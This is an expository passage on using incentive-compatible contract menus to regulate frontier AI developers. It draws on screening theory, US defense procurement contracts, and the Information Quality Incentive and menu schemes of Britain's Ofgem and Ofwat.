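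A regulator may decide that an extra option is not worth having. In Laffont and Martimort's model with three types of supplier, it is best for the buyer to offer the middle type its own contract only if that type's share of suppliers exceeds the product of the other two shares. If 40% of suppliers have low costs, 40% have high costs and 20% are in between, the product is 16%, so the middle type gets its own contract. If the shares are 45%, 45% and 10%, the product is about 20%, so the middle type shares a contract with the high-cost type.

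The low-cost supplier is tempted to imitate the middle one, so the more the buyer asks the middle supplier to produce, the more it has to pay the low-cost supplier to be honest. When middle suppliers are rare, the buyer would like to ask them for even less than it asks of high-cost suppliers, but incentive compatibility rules this out, so it asks both for the same amount. Economists call this bunching, and it never occurs in the paper's basic model with two types. A regulator that tests its menu on only one safe and one risky developer will therefore not see the problem.

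A third type causes a different problem when developers care about their reputations. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (1998), in *Too Cool for School*, give the example of a job applicant deciding whether to mention good grades. Workers are worth 100, 600 or 900 to the employer, and only the 600s and 900s have good grades. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises the 900s, praises half of the 600s and never praises the 100s.

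Suppose the employer believes that only middling workers mention their grades. A middling worker who mentions them counts as a 600. One who keeps quiet has an even chance of counting as a 900 or a 100, which averages 500, so middling workers mention their grades. The best workers keep quiet, like the worst, because they know that the former boss will praise them and they will count as 900s.

Feltovich and colleagues call this countersignaling. They tested it with two laboratory games that differed only in whether the receiver had some outside information about the senders. Play began almost identically in both, but over time many of the best types stopped signaling in the game with outside information, while almost none did in the other.

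A frontier developer with an excellent public record might likewise turn down a voluntary audit that companies with weaker records use to prove themselves. A regulator that treated every refusal as a sign of danger would then send inspectors to some of the safest companies. This problem arises only if much of the reward for choosing an option comes from what other people conclude from the choice. In Example B, the developers respond to fines and damages, which don't depend on what anyone thinks of the developers.

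### Adding a second hidden trait

Developers also differ in ways that have little to do with risk. In Example B, a safe developer might have valuable trade secrets and fear that an auditor will leak them. If it would pay more than $15 million a year to keep the auditor out, it chooses liability, and the regulator mistakes it for a risky developer. Similarly, in Example A, a safe developer that dreads a ruinous lawsuit might be willing to pay an extra $80 million a year to avoid one, and would then choose oversight.

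Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found this pattern in American insurance for long-term care, such as nursing homes. Their 2006 paper, *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, reports that people with more insurance were not at higher risk overall, although we would expect them to be if risk were the only hidden trait. Some buyers privately knew that they were at high risk, while others had a strong taste for insurance and were at lower risk than the insurers expected. An earlier version of the study, *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*, found that more cautious people were both more likely to have the insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home.

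These customers had private information about their risk and acted on it, but an insurer could not have inferred it from their choices. Oversight closely resembles insurance because it also replaces an uncertain loss with a fixed payment. If careful companies are both safer and more afraid of lawsuits, as seems plausible, the developers that choose oversight could be no more dangerous on average than those that choose liability.

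Two developers can also choose the same option from a menu although one is much more likely to cause harm. A developer with a 2% chance of causing a $500 million harm expects to pay $10 million a year, the same as one with a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion harm, so both will choose liability in Example A. A regulator that mainly wants to prevent catastrophes needs to distinguish between them, and liability alone will not do this.

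A longer menu may not solve the problem. Laffont and Martimort study a supplier that may be good or bad at each of two tasks. For a developer, these might be securing its models against theft and testing them for dangerous abilities. If skill at one task is only weakly related to skill at the other, the buyer's problem is much like one with three types of supplier, those good at both tasks, one or neither. If the two skills usually go together, few suppliers are good at only one task, and the best menu may have them do as much of their weak task as suppliers that are bad at both. In that case a fairly simple menu is the best available, even though the regulator would like to know more.

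When each trait can take many levels, some bunching is normal, meaning that different types choose the same option. *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening* (Rochet and Chone, 1998) proves that bunching persists even when the types are distributed very regularly, and attributes it to a strong conflict between getting every type to accept an option and getting them to choose the one meant for them. Regulators should therefore expect each option to attract a mixture of developers.

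The regulator can still make the mixture less misleading. In Example B, the safe developer's margin was only $15 million because liability was too cheap for it. If the regulator adds $35 million to the fixed cost of the liability option, the safe developer gains $50 million by choosing the audit, and the risky developer still gains $50 million by choosing liability. Trade secrets would then change the safe developer's choice only if they were worth more than $50 million a year. The regulator could also reduce the second trait directly, for example by having the auditor work on the developer's premises and take no copies.

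### Supervising the developer that chose the risky option

Identifying itself as risky doesn't make a developer's models any safer. In Example A, the risky developer causes an average of $200 million of harm a year. It would have paid for this harm under liability, which would have given it good reason to reduce the harm. Under oversight it pays nothing, so any improvement has to come from the supervisors. If they fail to reduce the harm, the victims bear the $200 million, and the public would have been better off with a law that made every developer liable.

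Oversight also costs $80 million a year more than compliance under liability. To justify this, the supervisors must cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1.2% or less, and further if liability would have led the developer to improve on its own. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists three constraints in Laffont and Tirole's model of regulation: participation, incentive compatibility, and moral hazard, which requires that the payments give the company a reason to make an appropriate effort. The oversight option in Example A gives the developer no such reason.

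Releasing supervised companies from some liability may be justified. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market and innovating. If society gains more from innovation than the companies do, it may be worth finding out in advance how risky the companies are and basing safety standards on that. Complying with the standards should sometimes remove liability altogether and sometimes only reduce it.

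In Example A, a reduction in liability would be enough. The risky developer prefers oversight by $120 million, and full liability would cost it $200 million, so the regulator could make it pay for up to 60% of any harm without making it choose the liability option instead. The safe developer's choice would not change. A supervised developer that had to pay for half of the harm would still have a strong reason to be careful in ways that supervisors cannot see.

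In Example B, the risky developer remains fully liable but has no supervisor, so the regulator will be tempted to send inspectors once the developer has chosen. Suppose the developer expects these inspections to cost it $100 million a year. Liability then costs it $320 million in total. It therefore chooses the audit at $305 million, hoping to be among the 40% that escape detection, and the regulator never finds out that it was risky.

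The regulator can avoid this by writing the supervision into the liability option from the start and keeping its cost below $85 million. With $60 million of supervision, the risky developer still prefers liability, which costs it $280 million. The safe developer has a much stronger reason to choose the audit, because liability would now cost it $90 million. However, the auditor has to be better, because separation now fails if the chance of detection falls below 55%, up from 43%.

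Theory also supports a menu that combines liability with supervision. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2004), in *On the optimal use of ex ante regulation and ex post liability*, model a company that knows how much damage an accident would do and a regulator that does not, although a court can find out afterward. The regulator can achieve the best outcome for society by offering a menu of rewards, penalties and safety standards if it can verify that the company has met the standards. If it cannot, some inefficiency remains whatever the menu offers. Supervisors of a risky AI developer should therefore concentrate on precautions they can check, such as who has access to the model and whether the developer ran the required tests before each release.

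## Paying for the truth and keeping the menu short: defense procurement

A competent developer may hide its competence if admitting it brings stricter obligations. Suppose a regulator wants serious flaws in AI models fixed within a week, but would give a less competent developer a month. If the regulator treats developers the same under either deadline, the competent developer will say it needs a month too. To get it to accept the shorter deadline, the regulator has to offer something in return. Economists call the developer's gain from this, after subtracting its extra costs, an information rent.

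For more than a century, defense ministries have bought from companies without knowing the companies' costs. Their experience shows how closely officials have followed the theory of information rents.

### Why the efficient firm keeps a rent

In Baron and Myerson's model, a low-cost monopolist could claim high costs to get a higher price, so the regulator has to let it keep some profit for being honest. To limit this profit, the regulator requires a monopolist that reports high costs to produce less than would otherwise be ideal. A low-cost firm that exaggerates its costs then has fewer units to profit from.

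Laffont and Tirole's regulator can see what the firm finally spent, but not why:

observed cost = inherent cost − effort

A firm that spends $350 million may have had a hard job and worked at it, or an easier job and relaxed.

Suppose a government is buying a new aircraft from a firm that is equally likely to be efficient, with an inherent cost of $400 million, or inefficient, with an inherent cost of $450 million. Either type can reduce its cost through effort, but the burden of that effort does not appear in the firm's accounts. With both amounts in units of $100 million, cutting the cost by e burdens the firm by e²/2. The best cut is $100 million, because beyond that point saving another dollar burdens the firm by more than a dollar.

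If the government knew which firm it had, it would ask for this cut, reimburse the remaining cost and pay a $50 million fee for the effort. The efficient firm would receive $350 million in total and the inefficient one $400 million. But if the government has to take the firm's word, the efficient firm can claim to be inefficient. It then has to deliver the aircraft for $350 million, which takes a cut of only $50 million and burdens it by $12.5 million. It still collects the $50 million fee, so it gains $37.5 million by lying. The government therefore has to leave the efficient firm at least that much profit to get it to tell the truth.

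The government can reduce the rent by asking less of the inefficient firm. A smaller cut needs a smaller fee, so the efficient firm gains less by lying. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the best level of effort for the inefficient firm in this example is

e = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)] × [ν/(1 − ν)] × Δ

Here ν is the chance that the firm is efficient, Δ is the gap in inherent costs (0.5 in this example), and λ is the social cost of public funds, the harm that taxes do to the economy for each dollar they raise. If λ is 0.3, e is about 0.885. The inefficient firm therefore cuts its cost by $88.5 million instead of $100 million, and the efficient firm's rent falls from $37.5 million to about $31.7 million.

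This is the trade-off between rent and efficiency. Asking for less effort from the inefficient firm wastes about $0.7 million, because its cost rises by more than its burden falls. Each dollar of tax costs society an extra 30 cents, so funding this waste through taxes brings its total cost to about $0.9 million. The efficient firm's rent falls by $5.8 million. Most of that would only have moved from taxpayers to shareholders, but society saves the extra 30 cents on each dollar, or about $1.7 million. Reducing effort any further would cost more than it saved.

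The balance also depends on how common each type is. If 80% of firms were efficient, the government would ask the inefficient firm for a cut of only $54 million, and the rent would fall to about $14.4 million. An option meant for a rare type can therefore be quite bad for that type.

### The menu in dollars

The government can achieve this result by offering two contracts. The first is a fixed price of $381.7 million. The efficient firm takes it, keeps every dollar it saves, and so makes the full effort. The second sets a target cost of $361.5 million and a fee of $39.1 million. The firm bears 88.5% of any overrun, and the government keeps any savings below the target. The inefficient firm takes this contract because it would lose money on the fixed price.

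The government has to keep the savings under the second contract because the efficient firm could easily beat the target. If that contract also let the firm keep 88.5% of savings, the efficient firm could take it and earn $44.2 million. When firms' efficiency varies along a continuous range, contracts that share both overruns and savings can work, as long as the firm's share is larger in the contracts meant for more efficient firms.

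The table compares this menu with simpler offers. The last column shows what the efficient firm has left after its costs and the burden of its effort.

| Offer | Payment to efficient firm | Payment to inefficient firm | Average payment | Efficient firm's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement of all costs | $400 million | $450 million | $425 million | $0 |
| One fixed price | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million | $50 million |
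| Choice of a $350 million fixed price or reimbursement | $350 million | $450 million | $400 million | $0 |
| Laffont and Tirole's menu | $381.7 million | $400.7 million | $391.2 million | $31.7 million |

The choice in the third row separates the two firms and leaves them no rent, but it costs the government as much on average as a single fixed price that reveals nothing. The inefficient firm makes no effort when its costs are reimbursed, and the added cost cancels out what the government saves on rent. Paying to learn a firm's type is worthwhile only if the government can use the information to get a better result.

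### Paying without cash

A safety regulator seldom has money to give to AI developers, but it can offer them lighter duties, faster clearance, relief from some liability or access to government contracts. Each of these can serve as an information rent. They differ in how much they appeal to risky developers and in whether they add to the danger.

Liability relief is a poor reward for safe developers because it is worth more to risky ones. If the regulator in Example A attached full relief to the option meant for the safe developer, the relief would be worth $10 million a year to that developer and $200 million to the risky one. Relief also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. The regulator could offer it more safely by limiting it to harms that occur even though the developer took a precaution that an auditor can check.

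Faster clearance may be harmless or dangerous, depending on how officials save the time. Moving an application to the front of the queue can save the developer weeks without reducing public protection, but if officials skip a test, they may miss a flaw that the developer does not know about. Similarly, a regulator can excuse a competent developer from duplicate paperwork at little risk, but excusing it from reporting incidents would remove the evidence that it is still competent.

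A $30 million government contract is worth about as much to a safe developer as to a risky one, so the government can use it to pay a rent without making the safe option especially attractive to the risky developer. The contract also leaves the safety rules intact. But it may put the model to more sensitive uses, and an agency that depends on a developer's product will be reluctant to punish that developer.

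In the aircraft example, the government wanted to limit the rent because taxes are costly. A regulator that rewards developers with favors should instead consider how much expected harm each dollar of benefit causes. If the government could provide the aircraft firm's rent through a harmless favor and ignore the cost of taxes, it would ask the inefficient firm for the full $100 million cut and accept a rent of $37.5 million. If each dollar of favor caused 80 cents of expected harm, it would ask for a cut of only $60 million, reducing the rent to $17.5 million. When a favor does more harm than the developer gains from it, the regulator should find another reward or apply one rule to everyone.

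### Two options may be enough

With many types of firm, the ideal menu has a separate contract for each. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, compared this with a menu of only two contracts, a fixed price and full reimbursement. Measured against reimbursing every firm in full, the simpler menu saves the buyer at least three quarters of what the ideal menu would.

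This result assumes that every inherent cost within a range is equally likely and that the burden of effort grows with the square of the cost cut. The aircraft example meets the second assumption but not the first, since it has only two possible costs, so the result does not cover it. In that example, a buyer that cared only about its own spending could save $37.5 million with the ideal menu and $25 million, two thirds as much, with the best simple pair.

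In *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, Chu and Sappington (2007) examined the case where high costs are more likely than low ones. In their model, the chance that a supplier's cost falls in the lower half of the range is (1/2)<sup>δ</sup>. A δ of 1 gives Rogerson's case, and higher values make low-cost suppliers rarer. When the range of possible costs is wide enough, the pair of contracts achieves (2 + δ)/2<sup>δ+1</sup> of the possible gain, a share that shrinks quickly as δ rises.

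They then replaced the fixed price with a contract that pays a lump sum plus a set fraction of the supplier's costs, and kept full reimbursement as the other option. This pair achieves more than 73% of the possible gain for every value of δ.

| δ | Chance of a cost in the lower half | Gain from fixed price and reimbursement | Gain from cost sharing and reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 89% |
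| 2 | 25% | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 6% | 19% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 77% |

When most suppliers have high costs, the fixed price fails because it either attracts few of them or overpays the rare supplier with low costs. Cost sharing gets moderate effort from a wider range of suppliers. In all of Chu and Sappington's simulations with bell-shaped cost distributions, the cost-sharing pair again secured more than 73%.

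A buyer may also be unsure how burdensome firms find it to cut costs. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, considers a buyer that cannot even put probabilities on this. If the buyer wants to minimize its expected payment in the worst case, letting the firm choose between a fixed price and cost reimbursement does as well as any other scheme. Some other schemes can match this guarantee, but any that sometimes costs the buyer less than this menu also sometimes costs it more. The result supports offering a simple menu when a regulator knows little, although a worst-case guarantee doesn't show how well the menu does in likelier cases.

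Sometimes even a second option adds little. In *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation*, Brown and Sappington (2018) studied how regulators should reward electricity distributors for controlling the costs of local energy projects. They found that letting a distributor choose among cost-sharing policies typically brings minimal gains.

These results suggest that an AI regulator could begin with two options, but they are about the average amount a buyer saves. When the options are a fixed price and reimbursement, the suppliers with the highest costs make no effort to reduce them. If the equivalent for AI were a choice between self-management and supervision, the developers that find safety hardest would do nothing beyond what their supervisors required. An aircraft buyer can accept this if the average savings are good, but a regulator worried about catastrophe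 cannot, because those developers may account for most of the danger. Both options should therefore include minimum safety duties that an auditor can check.

### Fixed prices and reimbursement in practice

American military contracts have rewarded results since the beginning of powered flight. *Performance, Award Fee and Cost Incentives during System Design and Development* (Hildebrandt, 2010) describes the Wright brothers' contract to build an aircraft for the Army. The contract set a price of $25,000 for a plane that flew at 40 miles per hour, and added or subtracted $2,500 for each mile per hour above or below that. The plane reached 42, and the brothers received $30,000. The Army had to be able to measure speed, but it did not need to know how much a faster plane would cost the brothers.

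Large weapons programs were harder to price in advance, and in the 1950s and early 1960s the Pentagon often reimbursed all of a contractor's costs and added a fixed fee. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, explained how these contracts weakened cost control. The government paid for any extra engineer a contractor hired, and a large technical staff helped the contractor win its next contract. Contractors could also blame almost any overrun on changes in wages, technology or the military's requirements, so officials found it hard to penalize them.

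Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued that every dollar shifted from cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts to fixed-price incentive contracts would save 10 cents. Under fixed-price incentive contracts, the contractor shares savings and overruns up to a limit. According to Hildebrandt, the share of military procurement spending under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts fell from 39% in 1960 to 14% in 1964. These figures don't measure how much the Pentagon saved.

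Williamson doubted that profit incentives or closer monitoring would reliably improve performance while the government bought each weapons system as one huge, uncertain task. He proposed splitting the work into separate components, which would reduce the risk in each contract and make it easier to see who was responsible for a problem. An AI regulator could similarly write separate duties for securing a model against theft, testing it and responding to incidents, instead of one broad duty to keep it safe.

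Later, officials relied more on award fees, which depend on their own judgment of a contractor's work. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, criticized the Pentagon for paying excessive fees. Officials often gave high grades, and sometimes carried unearned fees over to the next period so that the contractor could try again to earn them. A safety regulator that granted faster clearance based on its general impression of a developer could easily be just as lenient.

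Fixed prices can also drive suppliers away. Miller and Clift (2025) recount in their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design*, that Boeing lost about $7 billion on the KC-46 tanker aircraft and has since said it will no longer bid on fixed-price development contracts. L3Harris has refused to bid at a fixed price when the specifications are not settled, and other large contractors have become more selective. These refusals are failures of the participation constraint, and they can mislead a government about its suppliers, since a firm may refuse a fixed price because the firm is inefficient or because nobody can yet tell what the job will cost.

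France has had a better experience with fixed prices. Its procurement agency moved away from cost-plus contracts in the late 1980s, and nearly all French weapons contracts now have fixed prices. Euske and Wang, in *Cost Efficiency of Defense Procurement*, report research that found French cost overruns relatively modest. But the agency made many other changes to the industry at the same time, so fixed prices may not be the only reason overruns were modest.

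Evidence for cost-plus contracts has a similar weakness. Miller and Clift cite a finding that major programs with cost-plus incentive contracts were more transparent and made more technical progress in early development than comparable fixed-price programs. But officials do not choose contract types at random, so the programs may have differed in other ways. Hildebrandt also cites a RAND estimate that about two thirds of cost growth in weapons programs comes from the government's own decisions, such as changing its requirements, and no contract can make a firm responsible for those decisions.

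Changing requirements may be the main reason that buyers rarely use elaborate incentives. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, model a buyer that must pay for either a detailed design before work begins or renegotiation afterward. A fixed price gives the contractor a strong reason to save money but makes later changes expensive, so cost-plus contracts are better for complex projects. The paper draws on construction, where simple contracts of both kinds are common. Frontier AI resembles a complex project in this respect, so a regulator that expects to rewrite its safety tests every few months should be cautious about tying strong rewards to the current ones.

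Buyers may also offer weak incentives because they hope someone else will offer strong ones. *Free-Riding in Procurement Design* (Barbosa 2009) describes a contractor that works for several buyers. When one buyer gets the contractor to cut costs, the others benefit too, so each buyer does too little. Governments that regulate the same AI developer may face this problem, since a country that pays for better safeguards also protects users elsewhere.

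### Paying contractors for accurate estimates

Contractors often have a reason to bias their cost estimates. A firm may bid low to win the work and hope to recover the money through later changes, or estimate high once it is the only firm negotiating with the government. Officials may not object to low estimates. Dorey, Oehmen and Valerdi (2017), in *Enhancing Cost Realism through Risk-Driven Contracting*, argue that the usual cost-plus contracts have reinforced optimism on both sides, and propose basing the contractor's fee on a range of possible costs and their probabilities.

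Economists have long looked for contracts that reward honest estimates. Reichelstein and Osband (1984), in *Incentives in government contracts*, is an early example, and a formula from Reichelstein's later work is the basis of the scheme that Miller and Clift now recommend to the Pentagon. Chong Wang and Joseph San Miguel had adapted it for defense contracts in 2013. The government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a profit of

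profit = N/T + (N/T²) × (T − c)

Here T is the target cost the contractor chooses, c is what it finally spends, and N is a constant the government sets. A low target brings a higher basic profit, but also a larger penalty for each dollar of overrun. Because profit is linear in actual cost, a contractor that cares only about its average profit does best by setting the target at its expected cost.

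Suppose the expected cost is $100 million and N is 1,000, with costs measured in millions of dollars. A contractor that names $100 million expects a profit of $10 million. It expects $9.83 million if it names $115 million, and $9.69 million if it names $85 million. Miller and Clift turn the formula into a menu of 11 contracts, with targets from $85 million to $115 million. The contractor's share of each dollar saved or overspent falls from 13.8 cents at the lowest target to 7.6 cents at the highest.

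This is a true menu, and its arithmetic is correct, but it gives the contractor only a weak incentive to be honest. A contractor that overstates its cost by $15 million loses about $170,000, which is less than it might gain from having a comfortable budget to show its managers. One that understates its cost by $15 million loses about $310,000, and if several firms were competing for the job, many would give up that much of a $10 million profit for a better chance of winning. The scheme therefore better suits a firm that already has the work.

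The government could double these penalties by doubling N and subtracting a flat $10 million from every contractor's profit. But a contractor with an expected cost of $85 million would then earn about $6.1 million more than one with an expected cost of $115 million, up from $3.1 million. Strengthening the incentive for honesty therefore increases the information rent. Contractors with lower expected costs earn more under the scheme, although Besser (2025) says in a companion thesis, *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, that it removes information rents.

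The proposed procedure is also flawed, because the formula rewards honesty only if N doesn't depend on the contractor's proposal, and Miller and Clift would have officials review N after seeing that proposal. Suppose officials set N so that the basic profit is always $10 million at the target the contractor has proposed. A contractor with an expected cost of $100 million could then expect a profit of $11.3 million if it proposed $115 million, but only $10 million if it proposed $100 million.

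Besser acknowledges that the scheme can punish an honest mistake as heavily as a lie, and that contracting officers would need training to use it. For frontier AI, the first problem is probably the more serious, because developers often cannot predict what their models will do. A regulator could try the formula on something it can measure within a few months, such as the average number of days a developer takes to fix a serious flaw. Each developer would name its own target, and a more ambitious target would bring a larger benefit but also a larger penalty for each day of delay.

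### Certified data and the missing menus

American law mostly relies on a duty to tell the truth. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act, a covered contractor must give the government cost and pricing data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. Government auditors check its accounting and estimating methods. But officials may still not see the assumptions behind a contractor's cost models, its projected wages or its subcontractors' prices, as Miller and Clift explain.

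Such a duty works best for facts that already exist, like an invoice or a supplier's quote. Officials can prove that a contractor hid a quote, but it is much harder to prove that an engineer did not believe a forecast. An AI developer would similarly certify its test results and the record of how it ran the tests, while a menu might get it to reveal how quickly it could fix any problems the tests found.

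Despite these gaps in what officials can see, defense ministries have hardly ever used true menus. Under federal rules, the contracting officer selects from many types of contract, so the choice reflects the officer's beliefs about the job rather than the firm's knowledge. The Wright brothers' contract, McNamara's incentive contracts and later award fees all rewarded performance, but none offered the contractor a choice of terms designed to reveal its costs.

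Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School suggested a truth-revealing menu in 2007. Coughlan and Gates (2009) developed it further in *Innovations in Defense Acquisition* and supplied a spreadsheet to keep the options within a program's budget. Sixteen years later, Miller and Clift still left it to future research to test their version in real programs and find out whether contractors would respond to it as the theory predicts. Defense procurement therefore offers good evidence on fixed prices and reimbursement, but almost none on whether menus get firms to reveal what they know. Utility regulation is a better place to look for that evidence, because British officials offered companies real menus.

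## Making accurate reports worth the trouble: British energy and water regulation

In 2004 Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, began offering a true menu to the companies that run local electricity networks, and it later extended the menu to other electricity and gas networks. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem limits their charges for several years at a time. It bases each limit on a spending allowance for the company. The company keeps part of any allowance it doesn't spend, so it has good reason to ask for more than it needs.

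Ofgem called its menu the Information Quality Incentive. Ofgem estimated what an efficient company would spend, known as the baseline, and compared the company's forecast with it. The higher the forecast was relative to the baseline, the larger the company's spending allowance, but the smaller its share of any savings or overspending and the smaller its upfront payment, which could even become a penalty. By submitting a forecast, the company chose one combination of allowance, share and payment.

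### How the scheme rewarded an accurate forecast

Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives the version for transmission companies, which carry electricity and gas over long distances. The table below shows four of the options, with the baseline set at 100. The last column shows what the company gains or loses if it spends 110.

| Forecast | Company's share of savings and overspending | Allowance | Upfront payment | Result of spending 110 |
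|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 2.50 | −2.50 |
| 110 | 47.5% | 102.5 | 1.19 | −2.38 |
| 120 | 45% | 105 | −0.25 | −2.50 |
| 140 | 40% | 110 | −3.50 | −3.50 |

A company that forecasts 110 and spends 110 goes over its allowance by 7.5 and bears 47.5% of that, or about 3.56. An upfront payment of 1.19 to the company reduces its loss to 2.38. It would have lost 2.50 if it had forecast 100 or 120, and 3.50 if it had forecast 140. An accurate forecast is the company's best choice whatever it expects to spend.

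The upfront payment makes the scheme incentive compatible. Ofgem set each allowance by weighting its own baseline at 75% and the company's forecast at 25%, which on its own would encourage companies to exaggerate. The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015) illustrates this with the version for local electricity networks. Without the upfront payment, a company that expected to spend 100 would gain 3.4 by forecasting 130 and nothing by forecasting 100. With the payment, it would gain 1.7 by forecasting 100 and lose 0.6 by forecasting 130.

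In the transmission version, the cost of a wrong forecast follows a simple rule:

loss = 0.00125 × (forecast − actual spending)²

The loss grows with the square of the error, so small exaggerations cost almost nothing. On a baseline of £1 billion, a company loses £1.25 million if it overstates its spending by £100 million, and £11.25 million if it overstates it by £300 million.

A cautious company might be willing to pay the smaller of these sums. Suppose a company is equally likely to spend 90 or 130. Forecasting 110 gives it the best average return, but forecasting 120 reduces its share of any overspending. The higher forecast lowers its average return by 0.125 and cuts its worst loss from 11.88 to 11.50. Managers who would have to explain a large overspend to shareholders may prefer it.

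### What the companies forecast

Ofgem used the scheme in the first price controls under a new system called RIIO, which began in 2013 for transmission and gas distribution and in 2015 for electricity distribution. A few companies whose plans Ofgem approved early did not go through the menu. By 2017 Ofgem could compare the other companies' forecasts with what they then expected to spend over the whole period.

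| Network | Loss from a forecast 20 points off, per £100 million of baseline | Forecasts above expected spending |
|---|---|---|
| Gas distribution | £0.3 million | 22% |
| Electricity transmission | £0.5 million | 23% |
| Gas transmission | £0.5 million | 3% |
| Electricity distribution | £1 million | 14% |

The forecasts were too high in every sector. In its March 2018 consultation, Ofgem estimated that the electricity distributors would have earned roughly £100 million more if their forecasts had been closer to their actual costs. That was equivalent to a quarter of what they expected to earn from the menu and their share of savings. Ofgem took this as a sign that the distributors were not trying to maximize their profit from the scheme.

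Electricity distribution had the strongest penalties and gas distribution the weakest. The gap was smaller in electricity distribution, as we would expect if stronger penalties produced better forecasts. But the only gas transmission company faced the same penalties as its electricity counterpart and its forecasts were almost accurate, and four sectors are too few to settle the question.

The companies may also have been honest and then found unexpected savings. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), a consultants' report for Ofgem, found that most companies were spending less than their allowances while generally improving their service, which suggests that they had become more efficient. Some had also been lucky, because wages and material prices rose more slowly than Ofgem had assumed, and transmission companies did not yet have to connect new power stations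 that had been delayed.

Gas distribution companies expected to spend £2.1 billion less than their allowances, and two thirds of that saving came from replacing old iron pipes. Before Ofgem set the allowances, the safety regulator had given companies more freedom over how to do this work, but Ofgem based the allowances on the older, more expensive method. The companies may therefore have foreseen some of these savings.

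In electricity distribution, CEPA found that labor and material prices had made little difference, so they do not explain the 14% gap. Results varied widely between companies. Three expected to lose money by overspending, while the three owned by UK Power Networks expected large gains. CEPA concluded that efficiency was difficult to separate from forecasting errors and from the companies' use of their private information. The menu did not produce accurate forecasts, but this evidence does not show how many of the inaccurate ones were dishonest.

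### Why an exaggeration could still pay

The calculations above assume that a company's forecast has no effect on the baseline. Ofgem admitted this was not always true. For electricity distributors, it worked out efficient costs by comparing the companies' own plans. For transmission companies, which are few and hard to compare, it examined the projects each one proposed.

Even a slight influence on the baseline can make exaggeration profitable. Suppose a transmission company expects to spend £1 billion and Ofgem's baseline is also £1 billion. If the company forecasts £1.1 billion and the baseline stays the same, it loses £1.25 million by exaggerating. If Ofgem raises the baseline by £2.5 million in response to the forecast, the company roughly breaks even. If Ofgem raises it by £10 million, the company gains about £4 million.

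In September 2018 Ofgem considered a version of the menu with penalties four times as large as those for transmission. A company that would spend 110 would lose 4.0 if it forecast accurately and 4.5 if it forecast 100 or 120. The gas distributor Cadent had supported a stronger scheme in *Renewing the RIIO*, as long as Ofgem set out the terms in advance. The larger penalties would have made honesty more valuable, but the company in the example above would still have profited from its exaggeration if the baseline had risen by £10 million.

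Ofgem did not adopt the stronger version. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) had already concluded that the menu was not working as intended in its current form, and Ofgem dropped it for the next price controls. One alternative it considered was to base a company's share of savings on how much of its spending Ofgem could estimate independently. In Ofgem's example, Ofgem can estimate £600 million of a company's costs but not the other £400 million. The company keeps 50% of savings on the first amount and nothing on the second, so its overall share is 30%. According to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 framework decision*, Ofgem later proposed this kind of approach for electricity distribution, along with a separate reward for good business plans.

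This approach no longer pays companies to reveal what they expect to spend. It gives them a strong reason to save money where Ofgem has a reliable estimate, and limits their profits where it does not.

### Choosing after the regulator has shown its estimate

Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, used a similar menu in its 2014 price review. Anglian Water's *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) analyzed the results. Ofwat regulates Anglian, and Anglian was arguing for an end to menus, so it had an interest in the outcome, but part of its analysis can be checked against Ofwat's records.

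Ofwat placed each company on the menu according to the costs in its business plan, then let it choose a different position after seeing Ofwat's final decision. Companies kept about three quarters of their original positions. Most made one choice for water and another for sewerage, and Ofwat lists 28 choices in total, 21 of them unchanged. Anglian counted 26, with 20 unchanged, because it left out United Utilities, which kept both of its positions, and treated a small change by South West Water as no change.

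Some of the changes had little to do with expected costs, so an official who treated each choice as a signal of the company's costs would have misread several of them. Dee Valley and South East Water moved to exactly 100 because Ofwat had calculated their other rewards and penalties at that position, and they did not want to confuse people with new figures. Northumbrian Water wanted to be a national leader in efficiency. Bristol Water moved from 130 to 125, perhaps because of its coming appeal against Ofwat's decision.

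The small reward for choosing accurately probably explains the lack of interest. A company at position 100 that spent 10% less than the baseline earned 5.00% of the baseline. If it had moved to 90 beforehand, it would have earned 5.10%. On a baseline of £1 billion, the company earned £50 million from the savings, and choosing 90 added only £1 million. If it chose 90 and then spent the full baseline, it lost £1 million. Ofwat also delayed the effects of the choice until the next price review, which reduced the reward further.

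Anglian surveyed the regulation managers of all 18 companies and received 12 replies. Five managers rated the importance of the menu choice, compared with other decisions in the review, at 1 out of 5, six rated it 2 and one rated it 3. One manager wrote that the choice made a "trivial difference to the numbers."

Even this small reward was hard to calculate. To choose, Anglian had to model its revenue, debts and dividends over two price control periods and guess how Ofwat would settle the payments in the second. The Competition and Markets Authority, which hears appeals against regulators' decisions, called such schemes "complicated regulatory mechanisms that are vulnerable to misinterpretation."

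Another weakness was that companies chose from the menu after Ofwat had set their allowances, too late for their choices to improve its estimates. Ofwat wanted the menu to let confident companies take on more risk in return for a larger share of savings, so they needed to see its estimate before choosing. Anglian argues that a regulator that wants honest forecasts should let companies submit them only once, before it reveals its own view.

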